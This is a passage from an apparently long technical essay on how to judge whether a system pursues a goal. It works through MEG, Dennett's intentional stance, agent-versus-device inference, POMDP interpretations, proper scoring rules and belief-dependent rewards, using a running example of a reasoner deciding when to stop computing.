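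Since nobody can enumerate all reward functions, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell policies that pursue a goal from policies produced by chance. They convert the classifier's probability p that a policy pursues a goal into the ratio p/(1 − p). The ratio ranges upwards from 0, and a value of 1 means that the policy is equally typical of goal pursuit and of chance. A variant uses sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, so that only far-sighted policies do well.

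The capped example is small enough to work out without a classifier. If the policy treats "yes" and "no" alike, its table has four entries: at the start, after one result, after two that agree, and at a tie. There are 16 such tables, so a random draw produces best of three with probability 1/16. Each random goal assigns every action in each of the four states its own reward, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and leaves the probabilities of moving between states unchanged. Best of three is optimal for such a goal with probability about 0.117, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.9.

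That is weak evidence of a goal, and it has little to do with getting the answer right. With random rewards, computing at the start and after one result is usually better than stopping because it gives access to more rewards later. At the last decision, computing and stopping are equally likely to be better. All four tables that compute at the first two decisions therefore have the same ratio of 1.9. This includes a table that stops when the two results are tied and runs a third computation when they agree, which is a poor way to find the right answer.

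Xu and Rivera's own experiments support this. In randomly generated decision problems with ten states and four actions, avoiding actions that leave the state unchanged was the best clue that a policy came from a random reward. Policies with more options available to them also received higher ratings. The ratio is therefore useful for detecting behaviour that keeps options open. But for a computation-selection policy, thinking for longer also keeps options open, so it raises the ratio whatever the thinking is for.

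### What the score leaves to the modeller

MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer considers and how finely it measures them. If the observer records only whether the final belief in the leading answer is at least 90 per cent, MEG for the best-of-three policy drops from 3 bits to 2.68, even though the behaviour is unchanged. The coarser variable doesn't explain why the policy breaks ties, because doing so brings the belief only to 80 per cent.

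A utility can also predict a policy well merely because its variable includes the policy's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy can be maximally directed at its own actions. In the hidden-fact example, a utility on the number of computations alone reaches 2.10 bits. It predicts the first two computations perfectly but cannot predict when the policy will run the third, which happens 32 per cent of the time. If the variable is a full log of results and choices, a utility that rewards following the table explains every choice, however foolish the table. Abel and colleagues make the more general point that goals can explain any system that turns inputs into outputs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by excluding the system's own actions from the variables.

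Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no principled way to choose the variable. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these goals would be measured with a different variable. They conclude that MEG measures the fit between a system and a model of it, and cannot be an objective property of the system. This fairly describes the table above. The numbers aren't arbitrary, because anyone who chooses the same variables and conventions will calculate the same values, but a value such as 3 bits means little unless the variable is reported with it.

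The score also depends on the situations in which the observer watches the system. Suppose the cost of a computation rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and the reasoner keeps the old table. MEG for payoff minus cost falls from 3 bits to about 1.14, because a reasoner pursuing that goal would now usually stop after one result. Best of three is optimal for any cost above zero and below about 0.073, and the score is 3 bits throughout that range. It drops to 2.32 bits when computing is free, but a cost of one millionth is enough to restore it to 3, even though ignoring that cost would hardly change the payoff.

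Small differences between policies can matter just as much. Changing one of the four table entries so that the reasoner answers at once lowers MEG from 3 bits to 1. The other three entries are still correct, but the reasoner never uses them.

MacDermott and colleagues leave the remedy, measuring MEG under interventions, to future work. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) have since derived bounds on how well an agent's behaviour in a new environment can be predicted from its behaviour in the old one alone, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) responds to the weaknesses of behavioural measures by also examining a system's internal representations.

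### Pursuing a goal, defeating it and falling short

In the capped example, answering at once is the worst possible policy for payoff minus cost. It still has an MEG of 1 bit because assuming that the reasoner aims to do as badly as possible predicts the policy perfectly. Multiplying a utility by any nonzero number, including a negative one, leaves MEG unchanged. So if the reasoner also controls its answer, a policy that finds out the truth and then states the opposite has the same MEG for correctness as one that finds out the truth and states it.

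MacDermott and colleagues argue that this fits the idea that MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

A later measure builds in the sign and corrects for ability as well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG confuse the willingness to pursue a goal with the capacity to achieve it. They define goal-directedness as

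(the policy's average reward − random choice's average reward) ÷ (the best average reward the system is capable of − random choice's average reward)

A system that makes full use of its limited abilities scores 1. In the capped example, a coin-tossing reasoner has an average net payoff of 0.618. The table compares four rules for a reasoner that can follow the best one.

| Rule | Net value | MEG for payoff minus cost (bits) | Share of capability used |
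|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 0.780 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| One computation | 0.750 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Always three computations | 0.746 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Answer at once | 0.500 | 1.00 | −0.73 |

Running one computation scores slightly lower on MEG than answering at once, although it earns nearly as much as the optimal policy. The best-fitting model of an agent pursuing payoff minus cost computes at the start with a probability of 0.97, so the observed choice to compute adds almost a full bit to the score. At the next decision, the model stops or continues with nearly equal probability because stopping is only slightly worse, so the observed choice to stop adds nothing. The measure of Everitt and colleagues gives the more natural ranking. For a reasoner that could run only one computation, that measure would raise the score for running one computation to 1.

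A drawback of this measure is that the observer must know what the system is capable of, which Everitt and colleagues estimate by testing parts of the task separately. The capability of the optimal computation-selection policy is known, and its share is 1 by definition when the goal is payoff minus cost. The share is also 1 when the goal is correctness alone, because the policy is as accurate as three computations allow. This measure therefore can't separate the two goals, while MEG favours payoff minus cost by 0.68 bits because only that goal explains why the policy stops.

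## Comparing an explanation by goals with an explanation by mechanism

MEG scores a goal against random choice, so a goal can score highly even when a short mechanical rule predicts the same behaviour. The intentional stance, on which MEG is based, involves a harder comparison. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. That is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, though the method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will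 do whatever best serves those desires.

Beliefs and desires can be attributed to almost anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can. For example, a typical chess position allows many legal moves, but assuming the opponent wants to win leaves perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

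### One stopping rule, and twelve

In the hidden-fact example, "compute until one answer leads by two, then give that answer" is a design-stance description of the optimal policy. Anyone who knows this rule can predict every choice by keeping a tally. To make the same predictions from the intentional stance, an observer has to attribute to the policy a desire to find the right answer with few computations and a belief that each computation is right 80 per cent of the time, and then solve the decision problem. This takes more work and yields no further predictions, so for one fixed problem the policy gives no more reason to adopt the intentional stance than the lectern does.

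The comparison changes if the same reasoner faces problems with different costs, stakes and reliabilities. Cost and stake matter only through their ratio, so the table gives the cost of a computation as a fraction of the reward for a right answer. Each entry is the lead at which the optimal policy stops computing.

| Cost ÷ payoff | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
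|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Answer at once | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A mechanical description in this form needs twelve rules, all of which follow from the single desire for a right answer at low cost. That desire also covers problems that the table leaves out. For example, if each computation is right 75 per cent of the time and costs 0.01, the bottom row doesn't settle whether to expect a lead of three or four. The goal predicts four, but stopping at three lowers net value by only about 0.001, so a slightly imperfect reasoner might well stop there.

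The attributed desire is for the answer to match the fact with as little computing as possible. This desire refers to the world, because a right answer can't be defined without mentioning the fact, but it doesn't favour either value of the fact. The attributed beliefs describe the world. They include the reliability of the computations and, when the policy stops at a lead of two, a probability of 16/17 that the leading answer is right.

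Even a desire to match "the fact" may be too much to attribute to the stopping rule. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat has a belief about a boiler only because someone has fastened it to one. The same mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Similarly, a device that counts results and stops at a lead of two could serve a forecaster, a doctor or a factory inspector, and nothing inside it concerns company profits. Dennett's remedy is to enrich the device's connections to the world. If it could consult shipping records, read the news and choose between them, it would suit fewer other jobs, and with enough such connections only one interpretation would remain in practice. The bare stopping rule has far too few connections for that, so one can attribute to it at most a desire to match whatever two-valued fact its results depend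 on.

### The probability that a system is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They define a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. The observer starts with a probability of one half for each, and a set of candidate descriptions of each kind. Every description gives a probability to the actions that the system took. Averaging over the devices gives M(device), averaging over the agents gives M(agent), and Bayes' rule gives

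P(agent, given the behaviour) = M(agent) ÷ (M(agent) + M(device))

One test of this comparison used a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The device description assumed that the triangle chose each move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it. The agent description assumed that it headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was over 200 million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because reaching that balloon at all was difficult. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, neither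 description predicted its moves well, and the device description had a probability of 0.92.

The same calculation applies to the hidden-fact example. Suppose an observer watches the optimal policy answer 17 questions and, with average luck, the policy runs 25 pairs of computations, of which 17 agree. It therefore computes 25 times at a tie and 25 times at a lead of one, and stops 17 times at a lead of two. The device model that Orseau and colleagues use has a separate unknown probability of stopping for each situation, and gives this record a probability of 1/26 × 1/26 × 1/18, or 1/12,168. The agent model, with payoff minus cost as the only candidate goal, has a single unknown error rate for all 67 choices and gives the record a probability of 1/68. The calculation therefore gives a 99.4 per cent probability that the policy is an agent.

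The agent description does better here only because the device model starts with no information about what happens at each lead, so this result doesn't contradict the verdict that the stance adds nothing for a fixed problem. Suppose the observer considers all eight possible tables for the three situations, and assumes that the reasoner follows its table or its goal without error. The record rules out seven of the tables, and the remaining one had a prior weight of 1/8 among devices. The probability of an agent is then 8/9. If the observer had also started with eight equally likely goals, only one of which fits, the probability would be 1/2. Watching another thousand questions would change neither figure, since the remaining table and the remaining goal make identical predictions. For a single problem, then, the result depends on how many tables and how many goals the observer considered beforehand.

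Across the twelve problems, it depends on much more. If each entry could be any lead from zero to four, there are about 244 million possible tables. Any one of the eight goals is then about 30 million times as probable as the one table that fits.

A critic could reply that nobody would describe the mechanism with a table, because a short program that calculates the best lead from the cost, the payoff and the reliability is also a device. Orseau and colleagues face this difficulty in the most general version of their theory, where every computable device is a candidate and each extra bit of program length halves its prior weight. Some of those programs contain an interpreter that can turn any goal into behaviour. The description of an agent as a device therefore never needs to be longer than the description of its goal plus that interpreter, however many problems the observer watches, so the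 evidence for an agent can't grow without limit.

They suggest a prior that also penalises computing time. This creates the opposite problem: the prior penalises a device for the time it takes to work out what to do, but doesn't penalise an agent description for the time needed to solve its planning problem, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. The imbalance matters a great deal for policies that choose computations, because finding the optimal policy is intractable in general, and "it computes optimally" is a short description only if we ignore the work of finding that policy.

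Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to identifying agents by compression. The first is that a system with few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. The stopping table for one problem takes three bits to write down, and no description of a goal will be much shorter. The second is that the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it can classify a system that is optimal by accident as an agent.

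Varied problems weaken both objections, because there is more to compress and an accidental match becomes very unlikely. The second objection still applies to a forecaster who reads the twelve rules off a sheet. Only a thirteenth problem would show that the forecaster was copying, and adding one amounts to the experiment that Kenton and colleagues recommend.

### Reading beliefs from an internal state

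So far, the observer has seen only behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer also knows how the system works inside, and ask whether its physical states can consistently stand for beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the true state and has to infer it. The system is a machine with an internal state that changes with each input and determines its output. An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map from each internal state to a probability distribution over the POMDP's hidden states. It has to meet two conditions:

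- Whenever an input takes the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is what Bayes' rule gives, starting from the belief assigned to the old one.
- In every state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

A machine for the hidden-fact example needs only a counter that runs from −2 to 2. It goes up by one after a "yes" and down by one after a "no". At 2 the machine answers "yes", at −2 it answers "no", and in between it computes. The natural interpretation maps the five states to probabilities of "yes" of 1/17, 1/5, 1/2, 4/5 and 16/17. When the counter goes from 1 to 2, the odds go from 4 to 16, as they should after a result that is right 80 per cent of the time. If each computation costs 0.05, every output is the best action for its belief, so both conditions hold. (Biehl and Virgo deal only with problems that have no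 end and discount later rewards, but a slight enough discount leaves the best choices here unchanged.)

The conditions exclude some machines. For example, suppose a machine stops after two identical results in a row and remembers only the latest result. It is in the same state after "yes, no" as after "no" alone, so both histories must map to the same belief, which is possible only if the first "yes" carried no information. So no interpretation can treat this machine as gathering independent, informative evidence about a fixed fact.

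The counter, however, has too many interpretations. At a cost of 0.05, the same rule is optimal for all three reliabilities in the table, so mapping the states to beliefs calculated from 70 or 90 per cent satisfies both conditions just as well. A count of 2 therefore represents a belief of 84, 94 or 99 per cent, depending on the interpretation, and nothing in the machine's workings supports one figure over another. Levine makes the general point that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so nobody can infer both from behaviour without further assumptions, and in this case knowing the internal states doesn't help either.

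Biehl and Virgo accept this. They require beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct, so an interpretation depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings. The hidden state and the rewards need to exist only mathematically. In the natural interpretation, the goal is to match the hidden fact, but that fact is part of the POMDP and may not correspond to anything outside the machine. Checking calibration against actual results would settle which of the three figures is right, but it would require facts about the real world, which their definition leaves out.

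Their definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, so a reasoner that rounds its probabilities may fail the test altogether.

### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, again consider only behaviour and ask which systems one could treat as pursuing a goal. They combine the beliefs and goal attributed to a system in one object, a "teleo-environment". This consists of an environment the system could interact with and a success signal that may or may not occur at each step and that the system can't see. A system behaves like an ideal agent for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success.

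The hidden-fact example, when limited to three computations, fits this format. The payoff minus the cost always lies between −0.15 and 1, so adding 0.15 and dividing by 1.15 turns it into a probability of success. A right answer succeeds with probability 0.913 after two computations and 0.870 after three. The best-of-three policy is the only optimal one.

But McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. One construction that always works is to make success possible only as long as the system does exactly what it in fact does. Under this construction, the goal attributed to the best-of-three policy is to follow the best-of-three table, and the goal attributed to a policy that guesses whenever the results are tied is to guess whenever they are tied. Random policies have at least a trivial goal, since any policy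 is optimal if nothing it does affects its chance of success.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether one can separate agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. Its theorem shows that being optimal for some goal can't separate them. The theorem is less damaging to a method that gives more weight to simpler goals, because the trivial goal takes as long to describe as the table it copies and so has no advantage over it. McGregor and colleagues call the lack of any such ranking of goals a crucial gap in their framework, and they suspect that bounded rationality will help to fill it.

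The companion paper distinguishes two ways to model a limited reasoner. One can include a penalty for computation in the goal, as the hidden-fact example does, or leave it out and look for the best policy among those the reasoner is able to follow, as McGregor and colleagues do. The best-of-three policy also fits the second approach, because it is the most accurate of all policies that run no more than 2.32 computations on average. An observer can therefore say that it wants a right answer with little computation, or that it wants a right answer and is unable to do more computation.

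Similarly, an observer can explain the same behaviour by changing either the belief or the desire they attribute to a system. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal now, it remains optimal later for an updated version of the same environment. The update uses Bayes' rule to condition on both the system's observations and its not having succeeded yet. The second condition makes no difference in the hidden-fact example, because the reasoner can succeed only by answering. Suppose instead that the reasoner has to answer the same question twice without feedback, and succeeds if at least one answer is right. After two "yes" results it says "yes", and its best second answer is then "no". Under this update rule, the reasoner now believes that the fact is "no", because it assumes that its first answer failed. An observer can instead attribute the ordinary belief, 16/17 in favour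 of "yes", and a desire in which a second success counts for nothing. Both attributions predict that the second answer will be "no".

### Predicting how people plan

The stance is useful only if it predicts the behaviour of real reasoners, who are never perfectly optimal. This is hard to test for the choice of computations because thinking can't be observed directly. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) uses a task that makes planning visible. Participants see a map of locations, each hiding a gain or a loss, and choose a path from the start to one of the outermost points. Before they move, they can click on locations to reveal what they hold, for a fee per click. Each click stands for one step of planning. Participants can stop clicking whenever they like, but can't resume once they have started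 to move.

The score is the reward along the chosen path minus the fees for clicking, so choosing what to click is a problem of choosing computations. Its optimal policy predicts what people would do if they wanted a good path and low fees. Consul and colleagues report that earlier work with this task found that people's planning depends on both the structure of the environment and the cost of planning, as we would expect if they had this goal.

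Their own results show that people fall well short of the optimal policy. They developed a method for finding near-optimal strategies on maps too large for earlier methods. It first chooses an endpoint based only on the endpoints' own values, then plans a path to it. The strategies it found used clicks more efficiently than people did. Teaching people these strategies significantly improved their performance on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead, which no previous approach had achieved.

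This is consistent with how Dennett uses the stance, starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as the case requires. A general tendency to plan more when planning takes less effort and the pattern in thinking times that Russek and colleagues found in online chess are both easy to predict from the goal. Neither finding passes Dennett's test, though, because a simple rule of thumb might predict the same patterns. To pass, the goal would have to predict individual choices better than such rules do, in several environments that call for different rules.

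The clicking task also differs from the hidden-fact example in what participants want. They receive whatever is hidden on their path, so they have reason to hope that a given location holds a large gain, and also to find out whether it does. But clicking can't change what a location holds, so these hopes needn't affect which locations they inspect.

### Whether the goal is only in the observer's eye

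The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to Dennett about the status of such goals. Sufficiently intelligent Martians could predict human behaviour particle by particle, without attributing any beliefs to people, much as engineers can predict a thermostat from its mechanism. If having beliefs and desires only means that the intentional stance is useful, then people have them from a human point of view but not from a Martian one.

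Dennett replies that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. His Martians can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, a Martian watching reasoners solve the twelve problems could follow the electrons in a chip, the gears in a mechanical counter or the neurons of a forecaster, and correctly predict when each would stop. But it might never notice that all three stop at the same leads, or that all three would stop at a lead of three instead of two if the cost fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

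*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) counts a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Its example is a printed frame of 900 black and white dots. A complete list takes 900 bits, but a frame of neat black bars with a few stray dots needs only a description of the bars and a list of the exceptions. One can describe a fallible reasoner in the same way, by giving its goal and listing its departures from the optimal policy. If it makes 900 choices between computing and stopping, and 5 per cent of them are exceptions, listing those takes about 260 bits. Describing the goal adds some more, but the total is still far below 900. If half of the choices were exceptions, describing the goal would save nothing.

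By this standard, the goal is a real pattern in the reasoner's behaviour and not just an observer's habit. But the standard is easy to meet. The table of twelve rules is also much shorter than a long record of choices, so it is a real pattern too, and *Real Patterns* gives no reason to discard it in favour of the goal. The case for the goal depends on how it compares with the table, and therefore on how varied the problems are.

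Dennett also accepts that two interpretations of a system may predict it about equally well, and better than any others. He holds that one real pattern doesn't exclude another, and that there may then be no further fact about which beliefs and desires the system has. He expects this to matter little in practice for people, because their many connections with the world rule out nearly all the alternatives. The counter has hardly any such connections. Its three possible degrees of confidence are one such tie, and the choice between a goal about its own beliefs and a goal about being right may be another.

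## When a goal about beliefs and a goal about the world give the same policy

A reasoner that stops at a lead of two might have the goal of answering correctly, or only of being 94 per cent sure. Observing its computations may never show which, because the two goals can be mathematically equivalent. For any reasonable reward for confidence, there is a decision about the world whose best expected payoff equals that reward at every belief, and the reverse also holds.

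Statisticians at first treated learning about the world and making good decisions as separate goals. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's measure of information to compare experiments run to learn about the world, not to reach a decision. Morris DeGroot later connected the two goals. His *Changes in Utility as Information* explains that every suitably regular convex function of beliefs gives the best expected payoff in some decision problem, which he had already discussed in 1962 for facts with finitely many possible values. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Measures of confidence usually have this shape, since they are lowest when the probabilities are even and highest at certainty.

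### The proof for a yes-or-no fact

Let p be the reasoner's probability of "yes". An act a that pays u(a, yes) or u(a, no), depending on the fact, has an expected payoff of

p × u(a, yes) + (1 − p) × u(a, no)

Each act's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against p. The reasoner picks the act whose line is highest at its current p, so the best expected payoff, V(p), follows the upper edge of all the lines. This edge is convex. At any belief between two others, V equals the expected payoff of the act that is best there. That act's line is straight and is no higher than V at the two outer beliefs, so V at the middle belief is at most the weighted average of V at the outer ones. In the hidden-fact example, the lines are p for answering "yes" and 1 − p for answering "no", and the upper edge is V-shaped with its lowest point at p = 0.5.

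For the other direction, start with a smooth convex function G(p) that rewards the reasoner for its belief alone. Draw the tangent to G at some probability q. Because G is convex, the tangent touches it at q and never rises above it elsewhere. Now invent a decision in which the reasoner announces a probability q and a client pays according to the fact:

- if "yes": G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
- if "no": G(q) − qG′(q)

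These are the heights of the tangent at p = 1 and p = 0. A reasoner with belief p who announces q therefore expects a payment equal to the tangent's height at p, which is at most G(p) and equals G(p) when q = p. So the reasoner does best by announcing its real belief, and its expected payment is then G(p), which completes the proof.

A proper scoring rule is a payment of this kind, under which nobody can expect to gain by announcing a probability other than their own. It is strictly proper if every other announcement lowers the expected payment. If G is the negative of entropy, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the two payments simplify to ln q and ln(1 − q), which is the logarithmic score. So a reasoner rewarded with the negative entropy of its beliefs values each belief exactly as much as one rewarded with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, even though only the second reward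 depends on whether the fact is true.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give the general version. They use losses instead of payoffs, so their curves are concave, and they treat the lowest expected loss achievable in any decision problem as that problem's "entropy". They also show how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper scoring rule, which scores an announced probability by the payoff that the best act for that probability would have produced. In the hidden-fact example, the score is 1 if the announcement leaned towards the truth. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because announcing 60 per cent gets the same score as announcing 90.

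They consider the logarithmic score clearly appropriate for gambling, among other settings. Suppose a gambler splits a purse between "yes" and "no" at even odds, and wants the logarithm of the purse to grow. The money on the winning side doubles and the rest is lost, so the logarithm changes by ln 2 + ln q, where q is the share placed on the correct answer. The best split matches the gambler's probabilities. The same curve can therefore describe someone who values certainty for its own sake or someone who values the logarithm of their money.

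### Rewards for belief in longer problems

The equivalence still holds when a policy chooses a sequence of computations and each computation carries a penalty. A policy's value depends only on its average reward at stopping and its average number of computations, so two stopping rewards with the same average at every belief give the same optimal policies.

Robotics researchers reached the same result in a different way. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) let the reward in a partially observable problem depend on the agent's belief instead of the true state. They consider the objection that information is only ever a means to an end, so a well-defined problem should never need such a reward. They reply that designers sometimes separate looking for information from using it. For example, a surveillance robot may have to find out what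 is happening in a building before anyone knows what to do.

A rival approach keeps ordinary rewards and lets the agent make predictions, rewarding each correct one. In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) proved the two approaches equivalent. They showed how to convert a problem and policy of either kind into a problem and policy of the other kind with exactly the same value. Their theorems cover belief rewards that are the upper edge of finitely many straight lines, and one can approximate a curve such as negative entropy with some of its tangents. With tangents at 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the agent predicts "yes" or "no" and receives ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it is right and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it is wrong.

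Engineers can use this to train a system to reduce uncertainty by rewarding correct predictions. Calculating a belief exactly often takes too much computation, so Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, train one network to choose cameras and another to predict where a person is. The first network earns a reward when the second predicts correctly. For a yes-or-no fact, with a reward of 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, they calculate that the expected reward differs from negative entropy by at most about 0.31 nats, once a constant is added to align the two curves. People would call this system curious if they knew only that its designers wanted to reduce uncertainty, but would say it wants to be right if they read its reward function.

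### Curiosity or high stakes

In the hidden-fact example, suppose one reasoner receives a logarithmic score on its final belief and another receives 3 for a right answer. Each reasoner loses 0.05 for every computation it performs.

| Stop at a lead of | Net logarithmic score (nats) | Net payoff when a right answer pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.693 | 1.500 |
| 1 | −0.550 | 2.350 |
| 2 | −0.371 | 2.676 |
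| 3 | −0.322 | 2.712 |
| 4 | −0.356 | 2.658 |

Both reasoners run the same computations in the same order and stop at a lead of three. An observer who sees only those computations therefore can't tell whether a reasoner is curious or faces high stakes.

The logarithmic score acts like a high stake because it penalizes confident errors heavily. A reasoner that stops at a lead of three announces a probability of 64/65 for the leading answer. It receives ln(64/65) if that answer is right and ln(1/65) if it is wrong, a difference of ln 64, or about 4.16. If the client accepted only an announcement of 64/65 for "yes" or 64/65 for "no", the reasoner would in effect be betting on one answer with 4.16 at stake, and stopping at three would still be optimal. Any payoff between about 2.2 and 7.7 for a right answer leads to the same rule.

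Varying the price of a computation gives the observer more evidence. If the price halves to 0.025, the curious reasoner, which has the logarithmic score, continues to a lead of four, while the reasoner that earns 3 for a right answer still stops at three. A payoff of 5 would fit the curious reasoner at both prices but not at 0.15, where the curious reasoner stops at one and a reasoner with a payoff of 5 would continue to two. No single payoff for a right answer fits the logarithmic score at every price. But varying the price reveals only the shape of the reward. A reasoner working for a client who asks for a probability and pays by the logarithmic score would behave like the curious reasoner at every price, and so would the gambler.

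Describing the problem in words doesn't help either. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* models a scientist who is interested in whether a proposition is true and can buy noisy evidence about it. The solution uses Wald's sequential test.

### Adding curiosity to a payoff

Some designs reward both information and payoff. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, study active inference in problems where the agent chooses how long to observe before committing to an answer. They prove that the agent's objective equals the ordinary payoff, minus the penalty for observing, plus the information gained, measured in nats. Active inference fixes the weight on information at 1, whereas other methods tune it for each task.

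The expected information from successive computations adds up to the total drop in entropy, so one can apply this objective directly to the hidden-fact example. With a payoff of 1 for a right answer, stopping at a lead of two has a value of about 1.26, a lead of three 1.36 and a lead of four 1.33, so the agent stops at three. Gathering information for its own sake lowers the agent's ordinary payoff per question from a possible 0.794 to 0.742. Cooper and Velasquez report the same tendency to explore too much in a test where right and wrong answers had equal and opposite payoffs.

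In their other environments, the information bonus mostly helped the agent earn more reward. They attribute part of this to the difficulty of planning far ahead. A planner with a short horizon may not see that an observation will eventually increase its reward, and the bonus makes it observe anyway. In the hidden-fact example, the bonus makes the one-step rule continue at a lead of one, where it would otherwise stop, but not at a lead of two, where another result brings only about 0.045 nats. This short-sighted, curious reasoner therefore follows the same policy as a far-sighted one with no curiosity, and a designer who wanted only right answers with little computation might well have built it.

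### Rewards for belief with no decision behind them

The equivalence covers only convex rewards. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) allows the reward to be any function of the belief, including one that grows as the belief becomes more evenly spread over the possibilities. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) mentions agents that must balance gathering information against protecting privacy, and gives a reward of 1 for locating a visitor with confidence above some threshold. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes that some decision processes over beliefs can't produce the optimal policy of any problem with ordinary rewards.

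One can detect such a reward by offering free evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a short proof that, on average, seeing free evidence before deciding is never worse than deciding without it. The evidence lets the decision-maker choose the best act for each possible result instead of a single act for all of them. A particular result may still disappoint, and DeGroot points out that new evidence often leaves people less certain than they were.

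Suppose a reasoner receives 1 if it is more than 90 per cent sure and 0 otherwise, minus the usual penalty for each computation. It stops at a lead of two. It should then refuse one more result, even if that result carries no penalty. With probability 4/17 the result would disagree and bring it below the threshold, and it would then need 1.94 more computations on average to get back above it. It would give up as much as about 0.023 of its reward to avoid seeing the result, whereas a reasoner that only wanted a right answer would never give up reward to avoid evidence.

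The utility on final belief that fitted the best-of-three policy perfectly, with a MEG score of 3 bits, had no penalty for computing. It could therefore make stopping optimal only if another result would lower expected utility. A free result never lowers the expected value of a convex utility, so this utility was not convex, and no decision about the fact corresponds to it. It would also mispredict the response to free evidence. After two results that agree, a reasoner with this utility would refuse a free third one, whereas a reasoner that maximises payoff minus cost would be willing to take it.

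### Experiments that separate the two goals

When the belief reward is convex, an observer has to change something other than the penalty for computing to tell the two goals apart. In the earlier example, the reasoner rewarded for low entropy in its final belief and the one given a reward of 3 for a right answer both stop at a lead of three.

If the payoff for a right answer drops from 3 to 1, the answer-directed reasoner stops at two and the belief-directed one continues to three. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of intervention, but a forecaster who takes private pride in being right may ignore a pay cut and so look curious. It is better to fix the answer in advance, for example by having the client publish "profit" before the forecaster starts work. Someone who cares only about whether that answer is correct then has no reason to compute, however proud they are, while someone who wants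 to know will compute as before.

The two goals can give different policies when we change which facts matter to the client. Suppose the reasoner can also investigate whether the company has changed its auditor, an unrelated yes-or-no fact, at the same price and reliability. If the client asks only about profit, the answer-directed reasoner runs 4.85 computations on average and never investigates the auditor. A belief-directed reasoner that wants low entropy about both facts continues until it has a lead of three on each, which takes 9.69 computations on average. If the client asks about the auditor instead, the answer-directed reasoner investigates only the auditor, while the belief-directed reasoner doesn't change what it does.

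A belief reward can also be narrow. If it covers only the profit question, both reasoners ignore the auditor at first and differ only after the client changes the question. Designers often choose the reward to suit the user's questions. Satsangi and colleagues give the examples of asking where everyone in a room is and how many people are in it. A system that only has to count can stop before it knows where everyone is, and a reward for certainty about the count would make it stop at the same point.

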